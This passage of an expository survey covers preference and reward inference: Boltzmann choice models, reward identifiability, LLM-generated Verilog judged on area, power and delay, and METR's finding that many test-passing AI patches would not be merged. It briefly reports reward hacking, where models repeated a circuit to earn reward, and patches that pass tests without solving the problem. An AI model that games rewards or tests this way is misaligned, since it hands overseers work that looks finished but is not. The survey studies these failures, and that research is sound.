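The table gives the aim of fewest transistors a probability of exactly 0, so that no later evidence could revive it. People make mistakes, and most work on reward inference allows for them with the Boltzmann model, in which better options are more likely but no option is impossible. An agent with reward r and choice set C picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

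where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, applied a model of this kind to navigation and driving, where the data are noisy. It has largely replaced methods based on margins.

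If one transistor, one stage and one cell type each count as one unit of reward, the designer's choice of B gives the following probabilities.

| Circuits she considered | β | Fewest transistors | Fewest stages | Fewest cell types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| A and B | 3 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| A, B and C | 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| A, B and C | 3 | 0.2% | 35% | 64% |

With β = 1, if she considered only A and B, her most likely aim is fewest transistors and her least likely is fewest cell types. If she also considered C, the order reverses. The equal units are arbitrary, though, and treating one cell type as worth five transistors would give different numbers.

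The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, but people often make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a designer wants few transistors and has never heard of the gate in circuit C. She gets five modules of this form and uses B every time. A program that sets β = 1 and assumes she knew about C calculates odds of about 2,600 to 1 in favour of cell types over transistors, and each further choice of B raises the odds of this wrong answer.

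### When the program assumes the wrong options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan study this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she did not notice a cheaper, larger pack next to it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

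They tested the effect in simulation, on four grids of 20 by 20 squares. Some squares held lava, one was the goal, and every step carried a penalty. A simulated person showed the best path from her own set of options, and a robot inferred her reward while assuming she had a different set. They then compared this robot's performance with that of one that knew the right set. They call the difference regret, and it is negative when the wrong assumption happens to help.

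| Where the best path was | Options the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| in both sets | some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| in both sets | all of the person's options and more | −0.04 |
| in both sets | some of hers and some others | −0.001 |
| only in the robot's set | all of the person's options and more | 0.228 |
| only in the robot's set | some of hers and some others | 2.059 |

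The large value in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of almost 25. The median was 0 in every row, which the researchers take as a sign that the error often didn't shift the robot's beliefs enough to change its behaviour. Each row covers only 24 trials, with choice sets drawn at random, and no people took part. The researchers also tested a more realistic bias, in which the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, because "goal" suggests an end. This forced her through lava, and the robot learned a badly wrong reward.

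A wrong assumption about which options the designer considered can make the inferred aim more or less accurate. Suppose she considered A and B, but the program assumes that she also considered C. If she wanted few cell types, the program raises the probability of that aim from 1/3 to 2/3, moving toward the truth because of a false assumption. If she wanted few transistors, it lowers the probability of that aim from 1/3 to 0.

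The worst cases in the last row arise when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose a designer knows only A and an even larger circuit, and picks A. If a program assumes she was choosing from A, B and C, she appears to have picked the circuit with the most transistors and the most stages. If it also allows that someone might want large, slow circuits, it will conclude that she does. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options, because a set that includes everything the person considered can't produce this reversal as long as she had at least two options of different quality. But a larger set makes the robot more likely to assume she considered options she never thought of. They also suggest that the robot check its assumptions with the person when a choice looks odd.

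### What perfect records leave open

Suppose the program is given the designer's choice set, her β and a record of thousands of her choices. She builds B for 60% of modules of this form, C for 30% and A for 10%. Under the Boltzmann model, the reward of B exceeds that of C by ln(0.6/0.3)/β, or about 0.69/β, and exceeds that of A by about 1.79/β. These differences measure how strongly she prefers each circuit to the others. But adding 100 to all three rewards would leave the percentages unchanged, so they don't show whether she likes designing such modules at all. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) attributes the general ambiguity to the fact that choices depend only on differences between actions.

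With several steps, the ambiguity takes a less obvious form. Suppose we change an agent's reward so that it receives 9 extra points in some state and loses 10 at the next step, whatever it does. With γ = 0.9, the later loss is discounted to 9, which exactly cancels the gain, so the agent behaves as before. This is called potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the result that a Boltzmann agent's behaviour identifies its reward only up to potential shaping, however much data there is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour does not determine the reward in situations that never arise.

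Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which ambiguity remains for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons, and whether it affects what a user will do with the reward. An apprentice can ignore potential shaping only if it makes the same choices under the same conditions, where rewards that differ only by shaping all recommend the same behaviour.

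Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that observing behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can remove the ambiguity. In the example above, an agent with γ = 0.5 would value the later loss at only 5, so it would gain 4 points on balance by visiting the state and might change its route to do so. An observer who saw the same agent with both discount factors could therefore tell the two rewards apart. In practice, the observer would need to see an expert pursue the same aims both in a hurry and with time to spare. The 2026 review also describes a proof that, given enough variety in the environments, an inferred reward can carry over to a new environment even if the observer can't fully identify the reward.

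An apprentice can also create the variety itself by choosing the environments in which it watches the agent, as in Amin and Singh's method. If it can choose any environment, a small number of experiments identifies everything about the reward except its units and starting point, which no experiment can determine. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If it can choose only from a fixed list, they show that repeatedly picking the most informative environment does nearly as well as the best possible selection.

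The designer's case needs very little of this. A program could give her a module for which the three aims favour three different circuits, show her all three, and record which she picks. If she always picks the best option for her aim, one such question is enough to identify that aim. Showing her C and checking whether she keeps B, as in the first section, is almost as good.

Sometimes it is impossible to identify the reward exactly, so researchers settle for less. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies players who respond to one another, and seeks a reward that would lead to approximately the same best responses as the true one. Like Abbeel and Ng's decision to match the expert's results, this gives up on recovering the true reward.

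### Aims and errors

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns aims into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward paired with a planner, which converts the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. The observer sees only her behaviour, but they assume it knows her whole policy, so it can predict what she will do in every situation and would learn nothing from further observation.

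Any reward at all is then possible, because one can always combine it with a planner that produces the observed behaviour. Suppose a designer always builds the circuit with the fewest cell types. These accounts all predict her choices perfectly:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| As few cell types as possible | She picks the best circuit for her aim |
| As many cell types as possible | She picks the worst circuit for her aim |
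| Nothing | She follows a fixed habit |
| To do exactly what she does | She picks the best circuit for her aim |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. A program for any sensible account of the designer, with her real aims and biases, also determines what she will do in each situation. A few extra lines can turn it into the last account in the table, by running it and giving a reward of 1 to whatever action it outputs and 0 to every other. The same trick works for the other strange accounts, so they are always about as short as the shortest account. Reversing the aim and the planner together takes even less code, since it only adds two minus signs.

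They also argue that a sensible account is probably much longer, because it has to include details about human error, such as how far an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay, and why the influence seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In one comparison, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has written a complete sensible account of a person. The rest of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible account takes a single character.

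Choosing the wrong account can have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, without any assumption about rationality, whatever a helpful program does, there is some possible aim for which its regret is at least half the worst regret any behaviour could incur.

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example is more realistic than a designer who always fails. Alice has a very strong hand and must decide whether to call Bob's bet or fold. Only one pair of cards could beat her, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These aims are opposites, but calling is sensible in each case given what she believes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that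 the steps of her reasoning might show which aim she has, since she would be thinking about the cards in the first case and about Bob in the second. But an observer would have to know which part of her thinking was about the cards.

Evidence can resolve some of these ambiguities. "She wanted few transistors and overlooked C" and "she wanted few cell types" both explain the same choice, but they predict different behaviour once she sees C. No experiment can separate the accounts in the table, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. To rule out a designer who wants many cell types and always fails, we have to assume that people don't consistently do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning one that the observer can't learn from behaviour alone. They note that people judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time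 and often agree, so people must already share assumptions of this kind.

Even the experiment with C assumes that she chooses better when she has seen more options. Armstrong and Mindermann raise the case of advertising. A program that shows people manipulative adverts and sees them buy the product may infer that they wanted it all along. If VEXED listed C first and the designer chose it, she might have been glad to learn of a smaller circuit, or she might simply trust whatever comes first. One can test the second possibility by changing the order, as the researchers could have done with the stockings. But the program still has to assume that a choice that depends on order is a mistake rather than a preference for whatever is listed first.

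### Models of how people fall short

The usual response is to assume something specific about people's limits and infer the aims and limits together. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the relationship between what people want and what they do too complex for any simple model to capture fully, so any such assumption will be partly wrong.

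*More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behaviour by imperfect memory. In its model, an agent acts sensibly on what it remembers, and the inference method uses the agent's behaviour to estimate how its memory fails. This fits a designer who once knew about C and forgot it. The authors tested the method on a decision task but warn that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. They also assumed that both the agent and the observer know how the environment works, and this assumption fails for a designer with false beliefs about her cell library.

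*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well, assuming only that the learner's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero over time. It proves that an observer can then find out the learner's preferred action in each state but in general cannot learn anything more, such as how the other actions rank. Learners who follow the Boltzmann model reveal more, because they sometimes take inferior actions and take the worst ones least often. A novice designer's mistakes are therefore informative only if we know how she makes them. The paper adds that the Boltzmann model itself describes limited people poorly, because following it exactly would require perfect estimates of how good each action is.

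Researchers can compare a language model's inferred preferences with the ones they intended it to have, which they can't do with human experts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a model's preferences and decision errors together, then predicts choices not used in the fitting. Its predictions were generally better than those made by assuming the model acted perfectly on the intended preferences, by fitting only the errors while keeping the intended preferences, or by fitting only the preferences. So these models' departures from their intended preferences were partly systematic, and treating them all as errors lost information.

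Better predictions are good evidence for the combined description, at least against those alternatives. They can't confirm that it separates preferences from errors correctly, since Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to language models as much as to people. Nobody has a list of a circuit designer's intended preferences to compare with, and the nearest substitute is to ask her.

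## Generated circuits and code that pass the tests but would not be chosen

When researchers ask a language model for a circuit, they usually check first whether it works and then how efficient it is. LEAP's builders made a similar distinction in 1985 between knowing when a technique can be used and knowing when it should be. Researchers can now examine thousands of generated designs and count how many of the correct ones are worse than what an expert would have built. In software, a project's maintainers can make a similar comparison by judging code that has already passed its tests.

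### From a description to area, power and delay

The model receives an English description of a circuit and writes the circuit in a hardware description language, most often Verilog. The code is usually at the register transfer level, meaning it describes how data moves between storage elements at each clock tick but doesn't specify the individual gates. The function from the first section takes one line, which sets the output to (a OR b) AND (c OR d).

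A simulator then runs the circuit with a testbench, code that feeds in inputs and checks the outputs. The usual score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. According to *LLM-VeriPPA* (2025), the early benchmark VerilogEval does not measure the circuits' area, power or delay, while RTLLM, another early benchmark, with 30 designs, measures all three.

A testbench usually gives weaker evidence than LEAP's proofs, which covered every input. Abdelatty, Nouh and colleagues (2025) write that the tests in *Pluto*, their benchmark of circuit efficiency, cover the whole range of inputs. But the testbench they print, for a circuit that counts the zeros at the end of a 32-bit number, tries 200 random numbers out of about 4.3 billion. One 32-bit number in 65,536 ends in 16 or more zeros, so this testbench would catch a circuit that failed only on those numbers about 0.3% of the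 time.

Researchers measure a circuit's area, power and delay with a synthesis tool, such as the open-source program Yosys, which converts the Verilog into gates from the library of a particular manufacturing process. The tool reports the area of these gates and estimates their power. *TuRTLe* (2025), another benchmark, calculates delay by subtracting the time left over on the slowest path from the clock period. If the clock period is 10 nanoseconds and 3 are left over, the delay is 7. Some researchers also run software that places the gates and routes the wires, so their figures include some of the wiring that our transistor counts ignored.

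Synthesis tools now make the choice that our designer made by hand. Given that one line of Verilog, the tool picks the gates, and an engineer can set it to favour area or delay. A tool set to save area might well build circuit C, the OR-AND-invert gate with an inverter. An engineer who wanted few cell types would have to arrange that separately, for example by removing gates from the library. The model's choices still matter, though. When Abdelatty and colleagues changed the synthesis settings, they mostly traded area against delay, and the way an engineer had written the Verilog mattered more than the settings.

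### Correct circuits compared with experts' circuits

For each of Pluto's 114 problems, engineers wrote three circuits by hand, one to minimize area, one to minimize delay and one to minimize power. For the circuit that counts zeros, these designs cut a plain version's area by 33%, delay by 44% and power by 34%, respectively. Each was best on the measure it targeted and worse on the other two.

A generated circuit scores 1 on a measure such as area if it matches the expert's best, and 0 if it is incorrect or exceeds a set limit. In between, the score falls in a straight line. If the expert's area is 100 and the limit is 150, a correct circuit with an area of 109 scores 0.82.

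Abdelatty and colleagues tested 18 models on tasks that included improving a working but inefficient circuit. In that task, the best model wrote a correct circuit 78.3% of the time and averaged 63.8% for area, 65.9% for delay and 64.0% for power. These averages count incorrect circuits as zero, and dividing by 78.3% gives 81% to 84% for the correct circuits alone. A model could pass the tests by returning the circuit unchanged, and some models did little more than rephrase it.

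The other task was to write an efficient circuit from the description. The best model was correct only 55.7% of the time, but its correct circuits averaged 95% to 99% of the experts' scores. It probably solved mainly the easier problems, which may leave less room for a clever design. Abdelatty and colleagues attribute the models' general weakness to their training data, which contains plenty of Verilog but no labels for efficiency. Without a synthesis tool, a model cannot measure whether a change has removed gates or lengthened the slowest path. They tested models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are well behind the strongest of 2026, so the percentages are less useful today than the method.

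The problems may also have been too easy, and models may have seen the answers in training. Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025), in *NotSoTiny*, criticize earlier benchmarks for being small, leaning towards trivial designs and checking them weakly. Their benchmark draws on hundreds of real designs from the Tiny Tapeout community, adds new ones regularly, and is harder for models. It tests whether circuits are correct, and comparing the cost of two circuits only makes sense once both work.

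### Adding cost to the reward

In *ChipSeek*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning, using feedback from circuit design tools. The program checks in turn that each circuit's Verilog compiles, that it passes its testbench and that a tool can synthesize it. A circuit that fails one check gets no reward from the later ones. A circuit that passes them all gets a reward for each of power, delay and area, calculated as a reference circuit's value divided by the new circuit's value.

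Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on a later version of RTLLM. They scored the circuits by energy times delay times area, relative to the benchmark's own designs, so a score below 1 means an improvement on those designs.

| Model | At least one correct circuit in five attempts | Average cost of correct circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 57% | 1.04 |
| the same, after ChipSeek training | 84% | 0.88 |
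| CodeLlama | 43% | 0.94 |
| the same, after ChipSeek training | 77% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 70% | 1.02 |

Area, delay and power are averaged only over correct circuits, so each average covers a different set of problems, and a model that fails the hard ones is averaged over the easy ones. Chen and colleagues describe the RTLLM designs that the models were compared with as expert-written, but Pluto's engineers improved on them by about 19% in area, 23% in delay and 20% in power, using a separate circuit for each measure.

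When the researchers retrained the Qwen model without the cost reward, it wrote correct circuits almost as often, 70.0% of the time instead of 71.4%, but the cost rose from 0.81 to 1.91. A reward for correctness alone did not favor the lower-cost of two correct circuits, much as with LEAP's proofs. When the researchers kept the cost reward but removed the one for function, correctness fell to 57%.

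Someone still has to decide how to combine the measures. Energy is power multiplied by time, so if that time is the circuit's delay, Chen and colleagues' summary counts delay twice. *Alpha-RTL* (2026) gives a model a working circuit and its measurements and tells it to reduce area × delay × power, which counts delay once. Suppose a new circuit has 10% less delay, 15% more area and the same power. Its *Alpha-RTL* score is 0.9 × 1.15, or 1.035 times the old one, which is worse, while its score under Chen and colleagues' formula is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.15, or about 0.93 times the old one, which is better. The two formulas would train a model to make opposite choices here, and more accurate measurements would not settle which formula to use.

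Chen and colleagues let the user state a priority. During training they added instructions such as "Focus on minimizing the hardware area" to the descriptions, and gave each one a matching set of weights for power, delay and area that add up to 1. Models trained this way did better than untrained models on the measure in the instruction. For example, with DeepSeek-Coder as the base model, the error rate fell from 46% to 25% and the average area from 1.02 to 0.88 of the benchmark's. The training teaches the model to follow a stated priority, but the weights came from templates the researchers wrote, not from designers' choices.

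### Offering the designer several circuits

Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* that the importance of power, delay and area varies from product to product. They train a model to write a varied set of good circuits and leave the choice to the designer. They aim for a Pareto-optimal set, in which no circuit can improve on one measure without getting worse on another.

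Takeshita and colleagues reward each new circuit for how much it adds to the set so far. We can work this out for our designer's circuits with two measures, transistors and cell types, scored relative to circuit A. The three-NOR circuit, B, has 12 transistors to A's 18 and one cell type to A's two, so it scores 1.5 and 2. C scores 1.8 and 1. If we draw each circuit as a rectangle with its scores as the sides, all starting from the same corner, B's rectangle covers an area of 3. C's extends beyond it by 0.3 × 1, which adds 0.3. A's is 1 by 1 and lies inside B's, so it adds nothing. Takeshita and colleagues use three measures, so their rectangles are boxes, and they give 1 point for passing the tests plus the volume the circuit adds. A model that has already written B would get 1.3 for C, but only 1 for A or for writing B again.

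With this training, ten attempts by the larger of the two models covered on average 43.2% of the volume that all the tested models reached together. The original model covered 38.4%, and training with a single combined score gave 37.8%. The smaller model improved more, from 19.1% to 32.4%. The evaluation used only 45 problems from one benchmark.

When the researchers gave the model its earlier circuits but kept the single score, it often wrote the same circuit again, because a repeat scored as high as the original. They call this reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing what the designers wanted.

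Conflicts between the measures may be fairly uncommon in problems of this size. Takeshita and colleagues had a model write several circuits for each of 889 problems and found 78 problems in which smaller circuits tended to be slower. The others showed no such trade-off, so people who disagreed about the weights might often have picked the same circuit. The measures may conflict more in larger designs, because engineers can choose between whole architectures. For example, pipelining splits a calculation into stages so that new data can enter at every clock tick, but it adds storage and therefore area. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a review, reports that models struggle with such trade-offs even when they have the figures.

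As with PED's rules about cost, someone still has to specify the measures the expert cares about. If the program measures only transistors and stages, B adds nothing to a set that contains C, so the program has no basis for offering B, the circuit our designer chose.

### Patches that pass a project's tests

In software, the benchmark SWE-bench Verified has played a role like VerilogEval's. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, a model gets the code of an open-source project and a report of a problem, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the original repair and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. In real projects, a contributor submits a patch as a pull request, and maintainers, the people responsible for the project, decide whether to merge it into the code.

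METR, which measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human judgement in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it never saw, in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then examined 15 patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. They estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to repair.

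The table lists the faults in those four patches. Its last column is a judgement about how a project could detect each kind of fault.

| Fault | Patches with the fault (of four) | How a project could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or incomplete | 1 | a more thorough test |
| Too few new tests | 4 | a tool that reports which lines the tests run, though not whether the tests are good |
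| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | a program can detect missing documentation but not easily judge its quality |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 | a program that applies the project's written rules |
| Hard to read, fragile or hard to maintain | 2 | mostly a reader who knows the project |

Of these faults, the original tests were meant to catch only the one in the top row. Patches that failed the tests had the other faults about as often as patches that passed, so passing the tests showed little about whether a patch was well made, although four patches are too few to establish this.

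A project's tests may have little to do with its preferences. In one task, a function had to cut a piece out of a string without splitting what a reader sees as one character, such as an emoji with a skin tone. The agent's function begins with three checks that its inputs have the right types, while the maintainers' function has no such checks. Perhaps the maintainers expect the calling code to check types, or wanted the function to run faster. The project's 26 tests never supply an input of the wrong type, so they cannot detect this difference.

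### What the maintainers rejected

The judges in the 2025 study were METR staff, who do not maintain the two projects. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four active maintainers of three other projects review 296 patches by five models for 95 problems. Two of them worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. They knew that the patches had passed automated tests, but not whether a person or a model had written each one. METR asked them to ignore whether a patch came with its own tests, which made the standard easier for the models to meet.

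The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automated tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports unadjusted rejection rates of between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

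METR sorted the rejected patches by their main reason, so a patch with both a bug and poor style counts under only one. Two categories cover faults that the tests missed: the patch did not solve the problem, or it broke other code. A third, code quality, covers wordy code and departures from the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests passed them and had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

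### How far to trust these judgements

METR acknowledges that the models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. A model might have fixed its code if a maintainer had pointed out that it ignored a project standard. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality faults, so the rejections do not prove that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and later models may do better.

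The 68% acceptance rate for human patches is harder to interpret. Some rejections probably happened because maintainers disagree with each other or judge the same patch differently on different days. Most problems in the benchmark are also old, and standards may have risen since the projects merged those patches. On the other hand, the maintainers could have recognized a famous repair and accepted it for that reason, in which case the true rate would be lower than 68% and the adjusted gap would be smaller. They rated the human patches 90% of the way to acceptable on average, which suggests that they rejected many over small problems.

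METR checked whether maintainers grew harsher after seeing several patches for the same problem and found no sign of it. The gap in scores appeared in all three projects. The evidence that the gap is widening is weak, because the trend shrinks and loses statistical significance when METR includes only models that were the best of their time.

Readers of the 2025 study questioned its small sample and choice of model. One commenter on *METR Research Update*, the study's post on the forum LessWrong, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users want and asked for a replication with another model. The 2026 study partly addresses these concerns by covering five models and more problems.

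An unmerged pull request is weak evidence that a maintainer disliked the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 repairs by coding agents. Some failed for technical reasons such as incomplete fixes, but others remained unmerged because of timing or the way the project organized its work.

Maintainers can also accept code that fails to do its job. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged patches that agents had written to make software faster. Of 30 such patches, 18 delivered the improvement by the researchers' criterion, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of the 28 fixes that the researchers could check this way, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they did not show that the patch had helped. Speed has an agreed measure, and a maintainer who merges a patch without measuring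 it can miss such a failure.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic quality checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents and found that many introduced new problems. Most were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to maintain. The agents that introduced more problems had mostly written larger patches, and the differences between agents largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for patch size. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents differ more from each other than from people on several measures of code quality and maintenance. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that even studies of what happens to code after it is merged can reach different answers depending on how researchers choose to measure it.

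### Which preferences can become tests

Circuit area and code formatting are easy cases because people agree on how to measure area, and a project can write its formatting rules into a program that checks every patch. A program can apply such a measure as a second test, after the test of function, and researchers can train a model on the result. ChipSeek's training without the cost reward shows how much such a test can contribute.

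When delay and area conflict, no synthesis tool can calculate how much area a faster circuit is worth. If a designer states that delay matters twice as much as area, a program can rank circuits by her formula. But the formula may not suit her next product, and until she states it, there is nothing to test circuits against. Takeshita and colleagues' set of circuits lets her see the options before she decides. Her choice then gives a little evidence about how she weighs delay against area, as in reward inference.

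Unwritten conventions pose a different problem, since nobody may have defined what the program should measure. A maintainer can often recognize that a patch doesn't fit the project without having listed what would make it fit. Her comments on rejected patches turn some of that knowledge into something a program could check, and her own edits may also contain clues.

Stating a rule has its own risks. METR warns that working to improve scores on automatic tests may increase reward hacking, as happened when Takeshita and colleagues' models repeated a circuit to gain another point. A written rule can also be too broad, as ASK's rules were when an expert left out a condition. If the maintainers of the string function banned type checks from its folder for speed, a program given only the rule would also reject them in a function that runs once a day on user input.

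## Language models that put a person's preference into words

When a maintainer repairs an agent's patch, or a designer redraws a circuit that a program suggested, the edit records what the program offered and what she wanted instead. LEAP used such records only to prove that the designers' circuits were correct. A language model can also read the record and write a sentence about why she made the change. If VEXED suggests circuit A, which has AND and OR gates, and the designer enters three NOR gates instead, the model might write "prefers few transistors" and follow that sentence when it suggests the next circuit. She can read the sentence and correct it, and nobody has to list the possible features in advance. But "prefers a single type of cell" would explain the same edit equally well.

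### Reasons inferred from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built an early system of this kind for writing assistants. The assistant writes a draft, and the user edits it before using it. The fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) she inserts, deletes or replaces, the better the draft scores. The researchers assume that her edits come from a preference she could state in words, and that this preference varies with context, since people write differently to friends and to colleagues.

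Their algorithm, CIPHER, goes through the same steps for each new document:

1. It finds the most similar earlier documents, up to five of them, and retrieves the description of the user's preference that it stored with each.
2. A language model merges these into one description and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If she changed a lot, the model writes a description of the preference that best explains her edits, and CIPHER stores it with the document. If she changed little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it has just used.

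The last step treats small edits separately because a model that had to explain why a user left a draft unedited would infer that the user had no preferences, when the draft may have satisfied them.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarizing documents and on turning notes into emails, with 200 documents for each task. GPT-4 played both the user and the assistant. The simulated user had a hidden writing preference for each source of documents, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and tweets with emojis for research paper abstracts. The researchers didn't tell the assistant which source a document came from. The simulated user first checked whether the draft already met the preference, because GPT-4 always changed something when the researchers simply told it to edit.

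The table gives the average number of tokens edited per document.

| What the assistant used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 241 | 156 |
| One description, inferred from the first few rounds | 326 | 123 |
| One description, inferred again each round from all past edits | 290 | 134 |
| Five past edits to similar documents, without a description | 193 | 162 |
| The same five edits, from which it first inferred a preference | 204 | 121 |
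| CIPHER, with five retrieved descriptions | 165 | 50 |
| The user's true preference | 33 | 9 |

For summaries, using a single description for all documents was worse than using none, probably because the assistant followed it even where it didn't apply. CIPHER did much better, especially on emails. But its summaries still needed five times as much editing as those of an assistant that knew the true preference, so its descriptions must have left out or distorted a good deal.

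Because the researchers had written the preferences themselves, they could check the descriptions against them. They counted a description as correct if it was more similar to the true preference for that document's source than to any other source's preference. The version of CIPHER in the table was right 48% of the time for summaries and 47% for emails, where guessing would give 20% and 25%. Another version was right 57% of the time for summaries, but its drafts needed more editing (188 tokens per document). Results varied a lot between runs, so the difference may be chance, but less editing evidently doesn't guarantee a more accurate description.

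Some of the sample descriptions contain plausible errors. The simulated user's true preference for paper abstracts didn't include bullet points, but CIPHER's descriptions of that preference mentioned them in rounds 20, 111 and 193. The detail may have come from the Wikipedia pages, where it was correct. It could then have survived because CIPHER treats an unedited draft as confirming the whole description used to write it. If the user accepted a short, chatty summary with emojis and didn't mind the bullet points, CIPHER stored "bullet points" again as part of the user's preference.

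Gao and colleagues also had three people edit drafts from CIPHER and from the assistant that was given the true preference. The people left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged and 77% of the other assistant's. But the researchers told them which preference to apply, so the experiment didn't test whether CIPHER could infer a person's own preferences, which is probably harder than inferring GPT-4's reasons from GPT-4's edits.

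Later work has improved the method but has mostly left this gap open. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) builds on CIPHER. It revises a description until the model's text closely resembles the user's, and checks each inferred preference against several of the user's writing samples, which should remove details that only one sample supports. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares several ways of training a model on edits. It finds that none is always best and leaves a study with human users to future work. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) uses models to predict what change a user will request next. It finds some requests inherently hard to predict, so it adds a second model to determine when a prediction is worth showing.

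### Written principles recovered from choices

Companies that train language models collect many human choices between two answers to the same question. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to infer from such choices a short list of written principles that explains them. This reverses constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers by a list of principles called a constitution.

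For each pair of answers, a language model proposes principles that could explain the person's choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each principle to every pair to see which answer it favors. The program discards principles that don't help to reproduce people's choices or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. The best few of the rest form a list called the constitution. To test the constitution, a model uses it to judge the pairs without seeing which answers people chose. The score is the share of pairs on which the model's choice matches the person's.

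The table shows the average scores with and without a constitution. GPT-3.5 did the judging in the first row and GPT-4o in the others.

| Choices to explain | Were the test choices new? | Model without principles | Model with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes, such as cats over dogs | no | 38% | 87% |
| Majority choices of human judges | yes | 73% | 68% |
| The same choices, reversed | yes | 27% | 66% |
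| One person's 12 choices | no | 83% | 93% |
| Another person's 9 choices | no | 89% | 94% |
| 30 choices by people from one region | no | 58% | 77% |
| 80 choices by people from another region | no | 57% | 61% |

Without the principles, GPT-4o is like the outsider in the test of ASK's experts, who guesses a person's choices without knowing anything about her. On the majority choices, it predicted slightly worse with the constitution than without it. GPT-4o could already predict what people usually like, and the constitution's few principles seem to have distracted it from subtler considerations. The constitution helped greatly on the reversed choices, but its predictions were less accurate than simply reversing GPT-4o's unaided answers, which would have scored 72%.

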